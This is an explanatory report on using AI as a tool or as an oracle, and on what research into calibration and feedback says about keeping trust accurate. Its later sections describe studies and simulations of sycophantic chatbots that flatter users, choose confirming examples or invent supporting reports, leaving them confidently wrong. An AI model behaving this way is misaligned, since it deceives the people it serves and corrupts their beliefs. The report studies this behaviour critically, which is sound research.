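# Oracle Use and Tool Use of AI: Does Feedback from the World Keep Human Reasoning Calibrated?

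## The distinction and what it claims

A person can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a tool or as an oracle. In tool use, the person keeps or rejects an output based on something other than its persuasiveness, such as a test, an experiment or a later outcome. In oracle use, the person accepts an answer because it is convincing and makes no check that could show it wrong. People who draw this distinction often also claim that tool use keeps users' confidence and trust in line with reality, while oracle use lets them drift away from it.

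A programmer can use the same chatbot as a tool and as an oracle, even with the same question. In the afternoon she pastes in a function that miscounts the days in a billing period and asks, "What should I do about this?" The chatbot proposes a change. She applies it and runs the project's test suite, automatic checks that compare what the program does with what it should do. Two tests fail because the change goes wrong in leap years, so she discards it. In the evening she describes her job, her manager and an offer from another company, and asks again, "What should I do about this?" The chatbot recommends leaving, gives four reasons and answers each objection she was likely to raise. She is persuaded and hands in her notice. She will get some evidence over the following year, but she will never see how staying would have turned out, so even if the year goes badly she will learn little about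 whether the advice was bad.

The chatbot is the same program in both conversations, so the distinction depends on what she does with its output. If she accepted the code change without running it because the explanation sounded right, she would be using the coding assistant as an oracle. She could also check some of the statements in the job advice by phoning someone who used to work at the other company and comparing the two pension schemes. She would then be using those parts of the answer as a tool, though she might still have no way to check the recommendation itself. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) use "oracle" more narrowly, for cases where people turn to chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions.

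Even the oracle at Delphi was not always used as an oracle in the wider sense. In *There is no oracle*, Henderson recounts how the priestess told a friend of Socrates that nobody was wiser than Socrates. Socrates then went to a man with a reputation for wisdom, hoping to refute her. Henderson contrasts this with online arguments in which one side quotes a chatbot and expects that to settle the dispute.

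An outside check is anything that can show that an answer is wrong, however convincing the answer is. Tests, experiments and later outcomes qualify, as do proof checkers, which are programs such as Lean that verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Feedback is what the person learns from an outside check about whether the answer was right. A check can improve an answer without giving the person any feedback. For example, some coding assistants run the tests themselves, revise the code when a test fails, and show the programmer only the version that passes, so the programmer doesn't learn how often the assistant's first attempt is wrong.

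### Van Aswegen's essay

Duplessis van Aswegen (2025) states the distinction in nearly these terms in *Don't Worship the Toaster*. The essay, published on DEV Community, a site where software developers post, begins by observing that generating text, code and plans has become easy but judging them has not. When AI is a tool, van Aswegen writes, its output goes into a process that can expose its errors, such as compilation, tests, users or the logs of running software: "Reality is the grader." When AI is an oracle, the person has no clear way to test the answer, or "wrong" has no clear meaning, as with questions about what to believe, what will happen and what is best.

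The argument for tool use is that a programmer misled by the model soon suffers the consequences and so learns where the model fails. Van Aswegen therefore asks for a sketch of how to restructure some code, then reads the code and runs the tests, or asks for draft tests and compares them with the actual requirements. In oracle use, the consequences come late or never. On this account, people then accept answers because they are persuasive, without validating them, and become confident instead of learning. People may also slip from tool use into oracle use without noticing, since a fluent answer is easy to mistake for a reliable one. Van Aswegen's rule of thumb is that a person who cannot say how they would know the answer was wrong is in oracle mode.

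The rule is a little too loose. A programmer who knows how to run the tests can satisfy it without running them, while still accepting code because it looks right.

Van Aswegen accepts oracle use within limits. In brainstorming, in philosophy, or in looking at a familiar problem from an unfamiliar side, there may be no stable truth to converge on, and a chatbot can offer a perspective without being treated as an authority. Van Aswegen sets three conditions for such use. It should be bounded, meaning that the person treats it as exploration and not as instruction. It should be plural, meaning that the person asks for several perspectives, including unwelcome ones. And it should be owned, meaning that the output informs the person's judgement but does not replace it. Play is exempt because it doesn't matter whether the output is true.

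Under these conditions the programmer would ask for the best case for staying, the best case for leaving, and the facts that would change the recommendation. This is sensible, but it is not an outside check, since two opposed arguments can rest on the same false assumption. The conditions limit how much weight an unchecked answer carries. Whether people who adopt them become better calibrated is an empirical question that the essay cannot settle, because it is a practitioner's reflection on personal working habits and offers no data.

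Programmers had made part of the argument earlier. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, replied to developers who lost confidence in language models after a model invented a function or software library. Willison called such inventions the least harmful kind of mistake and said the real risk lies in code that looks excellent but contains mistakes that the compiler or interpreter (the software that translates or runs the code) does not catch at once. Krycho's rejoinder, *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, identifies that passage as a key part of the thesis. Tool use is limited by what the tests cover. The leap-year error was found because somebody had written a test that included a leap year, and when no test covers an error, the programmer must again judge the code by its appearance.

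### Other meanings of "oracle" and "tool"

In research on AI safety, "oracle AI" and "tool AI" are proposed designs for very capable systems. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, define an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposed tool AI while criticising the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to ignore it. In his scheme, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The agent then takes that action, whereas the tool displays the calculation for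 a person to use or discard.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from an oracle AI, which he took to be an agent with its own goals that people try to confine. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* nonetheless classed tool AIs as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Their dispute is about what engineers should build. Either design allows both tool use and oracle use, since a driver can follow a navigation app's top route without thinking, and a careful user can test an oracle AI's answers one at a time.

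In software engineering, "oracle" means almost the reverse, because a "test oracle" does the checking. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and define it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. In their notation, an oracle D returns true or false for a behaviour a, and the ground truth G always returns the right verdict. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). Test oracles cannot in general be both, and many give a verdict on only some inputs. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, testers rely on a person's judgement as a last resort.

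The same two failings can affect any outside check. A test suite is unsound if it passes broken code, which falsely reassures anyone who relies on it, and incomplete if it rejects good code, which may lead a programmer to distrust help she should have taken. The engineering sense of "oracle" is still current. *There's something odd happening in software engineering* describes a rise of "Oracle Driven Development" and compares it to marking practice exams, where mathematics has good oracles and English has poorer ones. The trouble with the question about the job is that it has no oracle in this sense.

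Engineers also say "tool use" when a language model calls other software, such as a search engine or a calculator. If a chatbot runs ten searches and then recommends that someone resign from a job, a person who accepts the advice because it sounds well researched is still using the chatbot as an oracle. The engineering sense overlaps with the one in this report only when the software checks the model's output, as a test suite does.

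### What "calibrated" means

A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 60 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A person's average confidence can match their average accuracy even when they are poorly calibrated. Suppose a person is certain of 50 answers and 60% sure of another 50, and gets 40 right in each group. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, but the person is 20 points overconfident about the first group and 20 points underconfident about the second. A person can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell true from false, by giving 50% confidence to every yes-or-no answer and being right half the time.

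Calibrated reliance is a way of acting towards an adviser, following it more when it is reliable and less when it is not. The idea comes from research on automation, where the problem, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), was helping operators of workplace and industrial systems decide when to rely on them. In that tradition, trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers regard calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, by varying a system's trustworthiness and recording how far people follow it.

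*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a work on lawyers' use of AI, distinguishes calibration from reliance. Calibration is the match between a lawyer's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do. Reliance is the decision to accept or reject an output after seeing it. Two rates measure reliance: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the usual terms for the failures, over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

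A person who agrees with an AI system may have thought the same beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore starts from the person's own first answer and distinguishes four outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | The person then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | changes it | Correct AI reliance |
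| Wrong | Right | keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

A person can know how reliable a system is overall and still make bad decisions about individual answers. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person who knows this follows it 70% of the time, choosing at random. On average, she accepts 49 of the 70 correct answers and overrides 9 of the 30 wrong ones. She gets 58 right, fewer than the 70 she would get by always following the system. To do better than 70, she needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as an outside check, her own knowledge, or a sense of which kinds of question the system handles poorly.

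People also form a view of how much the AI helps them overall, which can be wrong even when their confidence and reliance are appropriate. The programmer's tests show whether each change works, but not how long the job would have taken without the chatbot. She may judge every change well and still believe that she saves an hour a day when she saves none, and only a comparison with similar work done without AI could correct her.

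### Three questions for the evidence

"Keeps people calibrated" runs together several effects that may not occur together, and the claim is easier to test as three questions.

Correcting errors in the output is the easiest effect to get from feedback, because a failing test can stop bad code even if nobody learns from it. How well this works depends on how sound the check is and how much of the output it covers.

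**Does feedback correct the person's trust?** If it does, a run of failures should make her less sure of the next answer before its check comes back, and a run of successes should make her more sure. It also matters whether her trust spreads to other tasks. The programmer may come to trust the AI because its code passed tests, then extend that trust to its career advice, which has never been tested.

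**Does feedback make the person more skilled?** A programmer who keeps pasting in new versions of the AI's code until the tests pass gets working code, but may understand it no better than before. Van Aswegen writes that tool use "doesn't make me smarter", only faster at finding mistakes. To find out whether people become more skilled, researchers would have to test what they can do without the AI after using it.

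Comparing programmers with people who seek personal advice cannot answer these questions, because tasks with a check differ from tasks without one in other ways. They tend to be better specified, and the people who do them are often trained for the work. A cleaner design keeps the task and the AI system the same and varies only whether people learn the right answer. The claim would be doubtful if people who learn the answer stayed as overconfident as before, or if people who never learn it were equally well calibrated. This design needs questions with a known answer, and Cheng and colleagues point out that most research on reliance already concerns tasks of that kind. Researchers have studied questions like the one about the job much less.

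## What research on human judgement says about learning from outcomes

Psychologists have long studied how people learn from the results of their judgements. Much of this work concerns professionals who trust their own intuition rather than an outside adviser, but an intuition, like a chatbot's answer, can be convincing whether or not it is right.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning that cues a person could pick up are stably related to what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing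 options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong.

The conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view of intuition, in which an expert recognises a cue and the cue brings back information from memory that supplies the answer. If the environment has no valid cues, there is nothing to recognise, and without feedback the expert cannot find out which cues are valid. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. The tests gave them an outside check on their judgements. Researchers who questioned the nurses about particular cases identified a range of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

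Some professions meet the conditions much better than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that separated the two groups. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

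Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It can lead to overconfidence, because professionals who get ample feedback on their short-term judgements may feel just as sure of their long-term ones, for which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. A programmer who trusts a chatbot's career advice because its code passed her tests would be making a similar mistake, but about an adviser's judgement rather than her own.

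These comparisons do not isolate the effect of feedback, because the professions also differ in how predictable their subject matter is. Stockbrokers get fast, clear feedback from share prices, but that feedback cannot make anyone accurate at predicting them. As Kahneman and Klein explain, if public information could predict a share's future price, the present price would already reflect it.

Skill requires a regular environment, but feedback could still make people calibrated without one. For example, a broker who learned from her results that her picks do no better than chance could lower her confidence to match. Calibration requires only that people notice how often they are right and adjust their confidence, and the evidence on whether they do this is mixed.

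### Weather forecasters

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" or "wicked" according to the feedback they give. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) describes feedback as accurate and reliable in a kind domain and absent or biased in a wicked one. Hogarth's example of a kind domain was weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain soon learns whether it rained, which in US forecasts usually means at least 0.01 inches of precipitation at the official rain gauge.

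The National Weather Service has attached such probabilities to its public forecasts nationwide since 1965, which gave researchers a large natural record. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three further experiments in four of the service's offices. They covered temperature, precipitation at a point and over an area, and the effect of guidance forecasts on the forecasters' own probabilities. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes the temperature forecasts in detail. Forecasters gave a range for the day's maximum or minimum and the probability that the temperature would fall within it. A calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges contain the actual temperature about half the time.

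Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) drew on operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably, which in this field means that the probabilities are calibrated. A 1981 review of calibration research, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities.

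Ordinary people answering unfamiliar questions do much worse. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments from 1977 in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were 65% to 70% confident when they were right about 50% of the time. In the first experiment, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and 53% of their judgements were correct.

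Forecasters differ from these people in their feedback, but they also know their subject, practise stating probabilities and consult statistical forecasts before giving their own. Training studies test more directly whether calibration can be learned. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments in which training improved people's calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. Calibration therefore seems learnable but partly tied to the task on which a person learned it.

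There is also a mathematical reason to expect feedback to help. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a person whose probabilities obey the laws of probability should always expect to be calibrated if she knows the outcomes of all previous events whenever she makes an assessment. Let pₙ be her probability for event n, given everything that has happened so far, and let xₙ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The expected value of xₙ − pₙ under her own probabilities is zero at every step, so she expects the gaps to cancel out over time.

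Without feedback, a person judging a set of interchangeable events can expect her confidence to match the results only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose she thinks an adviser is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Her confidence in each of the next 100 answers should be 70%. But she already knows that 70% will not match the results, because she expects either about 90 or about 50 of the answers to be right.

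Now suppose she learns the outcomes. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the eleventh answer rises to about 89% if nine of the first ten were right, and falls to about 50% if only five were.

The theorem concerns what a coherent person expects of herself, which may not be what happens. If the adviser is right only 30% of the time but she never considered a rate below 50%, no amount of feedback will bring her confidence in the adviser below 50%.

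### Outcomes that nobody sees

Feedback can be prompt and clear but still misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. They fell ill because he was infecting them, so each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

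A subtler problem arises when people see the results of only the options they chose. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth analysed this in 1978 to explain how people can remain confident in judgements that have little or no validity. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) restates the argument using an employer who cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed. The success rate among the people she hires depends on her judgement, but also on the share of applicants who were suitable (the base rate), the share she hires (the selection ratio), and what she does for the people she hires afterwards (the treatment effect).

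Suppose 100 people apply to each of two employers. At the first firm, 60 applicants would do the job well without help, and another 20 would do it well with the mentoring that the firm gives every new recruit. The first employer's interviews don't help her identify better applicants, so on average 16 of the 20 people she hires succeed. At the second firm the work is harder, and only 20 applicants would succeed even with mentoring. The second employer interviews well and hires 20 people, of whom 8 succeed.

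| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed if hired | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Successes among those hired | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Would have succeeded among those rejected | 64 of 80 (80%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Value of the interviews | 0 points | 25 points |

Each employer sees only the second row. The first employer has good reason to think she judges people well, though she would have done as well by choosing at random. The second may stop trusting interviews that work.

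Let h be the success rate among those hired, r the rate the rejected would have had, s the share hired and b the base rate. Then b = sh + (1 − s)r, and the value of the interviews is h − r. An employer knows s and sees h, but she cannot work out r unless she also knows b. Hiring the same way for more years will make her estimate of h more precise but give her no information about r.

Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found that people can learn, and keep, overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. Memory may add to the overconfidence. They cite experiments by William Estes, which found that people stored outcomes as counts rather than probabilities. Turning a count into a probability requires attention to the times the event did not happen, which people tend to neglect. The first employer may remember her 16 good recruits more readily than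 the total of 20 she hired.

To find out whether her interviews work, she could hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom she would normally reject. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate the cost of such experiments with a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, which itself raises their tips, so his predictions come true. He could test his belief by serving some supposed good tippers badly and some supposed poor tippers well, but if his judgement is sound, he will lose money. Even people who understand the problem may decide against testing their judgement.

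### Why experience often fails to teach

Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that learning from experience is far harder than learning from a teacher or in a laboratory. As Einhorn and Hogarth summarise him, people outside the laboratory may not know that there is anything to learn. If they do, it may be unclear what they should learn, and afterwards they may be unable to tell whether they have learned it. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, have a defined question and a score.

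Two years earlier, Kenneth Hammond had ranked ways of learning how one thing depends on another, from true experiments down to unaided intuition, and observed that the most powerful are the least feasible. People therefore mostly use intuition, the weakest, and seem largely unaware of how weak it is. High stakes do not reliably make up for this. Einhorn and Hogarth cite evidence that larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

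Kahneman's account of his early work suggests that clear feedback is not always enough to correct overconfidence, though it is only one man's recollection. As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, he assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview, and felt that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. He understood and accepted this, but still felt just as sure about each new candidate. He coined the term "illusion of validity" for such unjustified confidence.

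Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on how good it is. Weak, repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that as people read more of a case study, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew. A long, coherent answer from an adviser could plausibly have the same effect.

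Researchers have found that in tasks where even the best available rule is often wrong, outcome feedback after each case makes people's judgements less consistent and so less accurate. Someone who changes her method after every failure will abandon good methods along with bad ones. She needs results from many cases to tell them apart.

### What useful feedback requires

Kahneman and Klein require feedback to be fast and clear, so that a person can connect the result with her judgement and cannot read a failure as a success. Feedback should also cover the cases not chosen, as the employer's problem shows. When the results of the rejected options stay hidden, the results of the accepted ones are weak evidence of how good the choice was.

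The last property is independence from the adviser. The physician's feedback lacked it because he caused the outcomes he predicted. An adviser can also influence the person doing the checking. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, ran three experiments in which some people estimated an unknown quantity before seeing an adviser's estimate and others saw the adviser's estimate first. Someone in the second group who arrives at a similar number has not independently confirmed the adviser's estimate, because it may have shaped her own. Asking a chatbot whether its earlier answer was right is not an independent check either.

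Uses of AI vary on all four properties.

| Use of AI | Speed | Clarity | Cases not chosen | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a compiler error | Seconds | The code compiles or it does not | Other fixes are as easy to try | Full |
| Changing code that has a test suite | Minutes | Clear for whatever the tests cover | The tests can run on rejected versions too | Full, unless the AI also wrote the tests |
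| Forecasting next month's sales | A month | Clear if the forecast is a number | The same result can score rival forecasts | Weaker if the forecast sets the advertising budget |
| Shortlisting job applicants | Months or years | Depends on managers' ratings | Nothing about those rejected | Weaker if managers favour the people the AI rated highly |
| Deciding whether to leave a job | Years | A bad year has many possible causes | Nothing about the job given up | Weak if the person asks the chatbot how things turned out |

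Tool use and oracle use are therefore the ends of a scale. A person in the first row can hardly avoid finding out that an answer failed, while a person in the last row may never find out. The sales forecaster and the recruiter are in between, with checks that can show some errors but not others. The scale is rough because a use can score well on some properties and badly on others. For example, a chatbot's share tip gets a quick and exact result, and the investor can look up the shares she didn't buy, but luck affects each result so much that she would need a great many tips to judge the chatbot.

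The table also shows only what feedback is available for a task, and people may not use it. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. Adding the two prices quickly shows that this is wrong, because the total would be $1.20. Yet about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Those students had a fast, clear and independent check available but accepted an answer because it felt right.

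People can also move a use of AI along the scale. A firm that shortlists applicants with AI could interview a random few of those the system rejected, which would supply some of the missing cases. The programmer with the job offer could write down how likely she thinks she is to be promoted within 18 months at the new company before asking the chatbot for its estimate. Eighteen months later, she could compare the two independent forecasts with whether she was promoted. She would learn little about the chatbot's reliability from one result, but a good deal from a record of 50 such forecasts.

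## Models of a rational person who consults an agreeable chatbot

Useful feedback has to be independent of the adviser, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users weakens that independence. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train models on ratings from users, who often rate agreement highly. Several researchers have modeled mathematically how such a chatbot would affect a perfectly rational person, who applies Bayes' rule to everything she learns. If even she can become sure of something false, careless thinking need not be the reason real people do.

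### Sycophancy as biased sampling

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a fault in how a chatbot chooses examples. A user sees some evidence, forms a hypothesis and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its examples from the world, so as they accumulate, she comes to favour whichever of her hypotheses fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from her hypothesis, so it returns what she would expect to see if she were right. She treats these examples as independent evidence and becomes more confident in her hypothesis.

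This can happen even if the chatbot says nothing false, the user is not prone to wishful thinking, and her only mistake is about where the examples come from.

Suppose an urn contains red and blue balls. Under hypothesis A, 80% of draws are red, and under hypothesis B, 40% are. The user thinks A and B are equally likely. She names A, and the chatbot reports three reds. Each red is twice as likely under A as under B, so three reds multiply the odds on A by eight, and her belief in A rises from 50% to 89%. It rises to 89% whether A or B is true, because the chatbot's report isn't based on draws from the urn.

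The average belief across many such users behaves differently. Suppose that they all start with the same beliefs and that each names a hypothesis at random, in proportion to those beliefs. Let p(h) be their belief in hypothesis h, and let p(d | h) be the probability of example d if h is true. Across all the users, example d then turns up with probability

m(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), summed over the hypotheses.

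By Bayes' rule, a user who sees d gives h a probability of p(d | h) p(h) / m(d). The average belief in h is the sum of this probability over every possible d, weighted by m(d). The m(d) terms cancel, leaving p(h) times the sum of p(d | h) over all d. That sum is 1, so the average belief is still p(h). The average doesn't change because the users as a group receive exactly the mixture of examples they expected.

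The urn gives the same result. One red ball raises a user's belief in A from 50% to 67%, and one blue ball lowers it to 25%. Users who name A see red 80% of the time, so their average belief in A after one draw is 58%. Users who name B see red 40% of the time, so their average belief in A is 42%. Because half the users name each hypothesis, the overall mean stays at 50%. If the chatbot had drawn from the urn and A were true, the mean would have risen to 58% after one draw and kept rising with further draws.

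Individual users still grow surer. If the chatbot keeps drawing from A for a user who named A, ten draws will typically include eight reds and two blues, which raise her confidence in A to 97%. A user who named B will typically see four reds and six blues, which raise his confidence in B to 98%. In a group split equally between such users, everyone would be almost certain but only half would be right, which is overconfidence of nearly 50 percentage points.

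A user might also choose which hypothesis to name on each turn, with probability proportional to her current belief in it. Some users would then switch sides early on, but the mean belief across users would still stay at 50% while individual beliefs drifted towards 0% or 100%.

### A number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People tended to guess something narrower, such as increasing even numbers, and then propose triples that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a study of language models playing similar games, explains that when a guess is narrower than the true rule, only a triple that breaks the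 guess can prove it wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that people who try more such triples find the rule sooner and more often.

In the new version, 557 participants recruited online had to find the rule "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, stated a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their rule was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose the other two. Batista and Griffiths varied its instructions. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both triples fit the true rule.

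| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the chatbot had instructions to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically but no instructions about which triples to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is more than with the default chatbot, but with about 100 people in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. The result suggests that flattering language and biased examples are separate problems.

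Random examples worked best, even better than examples chosen to contradict the participant. This may be because a chatbot that always contradicts the user is still reacting to what the user said. The triple 2-8-14 refutes "increases by 2", but it still goes up in equal steps, so a participant could switch to "even numbers in equal steps" and still be wrong. A random list would more often include triples that decrease or have unequal steps.

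The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. The gap in discovery between confirming and disconfirming examples was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one (p = 0.043, one-sided test). The large gap between the default chatbot and random examples was significant (p < 0.001), but Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their planned tests. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

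The figures also allow a rough estimate of calibration. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, and confidence fell by an average of 57 points in the random group, so the group's average must have started at 57 or higher and ended at 43 or lower. About 30% of that group were right. Participants with the default chatbot had seen the same first triple, so their confidence probably started at a similar level. It rose by 5 points, which would put it above 60 at the end, when only 6% of them were right.

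In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and those who dropped out may have been the most confused. But uneven dropout cannot account for the main difference in confidence. If everyone missing from the random group had kept their first rating, average confidence in that group would still have fallen by about 48 points.

The task was also short, taking a median of 5.4 minutes, and participants had no stake in the rule. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and that stronger prior beliefs, such as political ones, might be harder to shift. They also cannot say why the default chatbot chose confirming triples. It may have treated a stated rule as a request for examples of that rule, which would be reasonable in a different conversation.

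The experiment varied whether the examples depended on what the participant had said. It did not vary feedback, since no group learned during the task whether its rule was right. People who got independent examples became much less confident, and for most of them this was justified.

### Delusional spirals in simulation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation. They wanted to explain reported cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot. Their user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulations the true answer is yes. Each round has four steps:

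1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks up two findings. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two findings at random and reports it truthfully.
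4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's belief in the false answer increases over time. It is catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% confident of that answer within 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues chose 99% as the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. The chatbot is not designed to persuade her of anything in particular, so any spiral comes from the exchange itself.

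Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she reaches 99% once one side has 12 more reports than the other. With an impartial chatbot, the false side gets that far ahead less than 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Even when π was 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. When π was 1, half of the users became convinced of the false answer.

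A chatbot that invented reports at random also misled people, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every level of π. Its errors did not depend on what the user had said, so they tended to cancel out. The sycophantic chatbot's errors accumulate because each one makes the user more likely to repeat the same opinion, which the chatbot then supports again.

The fully sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model supports the user's stated opinion every time. The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's analysis is less extreme. It draws typical examples from the user's hypothesis, so it sometimes returns one that counts against that hypothesis. The difference matters when users start with a leaning. If they begin 60% confident of the false answer, their average confidence stays at 60% with Batista and Griffiths's chatbot, so about 60% of them eventually become convinced of that answer.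 With the fully sycophantic chatbot, the model's rules imply that about 74% do.

Nearly all users of the impartial chatbot moved towards the truth, even though they also had no outside check on its reports. So in these models, relying on a chatbot without checking it, as in oracle use, is not enough by itself to cause the drift into false certainty. People drift because the agreeable chatbot's reports depend on what they say, and they don't know this.

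It is uncertain how often real chatbots behave like the simulated one. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate for π, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the same study, which used medical and mathematical questions, found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that answers changed from correct to incorrect in only 14.7%. Neither figure directly measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to suit its user.

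The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports the results of a set of simulations, although its headline calls them a proof. The article notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and leaves open how often spirals happen to real people.

### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Developers might try to solve the problem by making chatbots cite real sources. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true findings but can choose which one to mention. Spirals became less common, but their rate still increased with π and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when π was 0.1.

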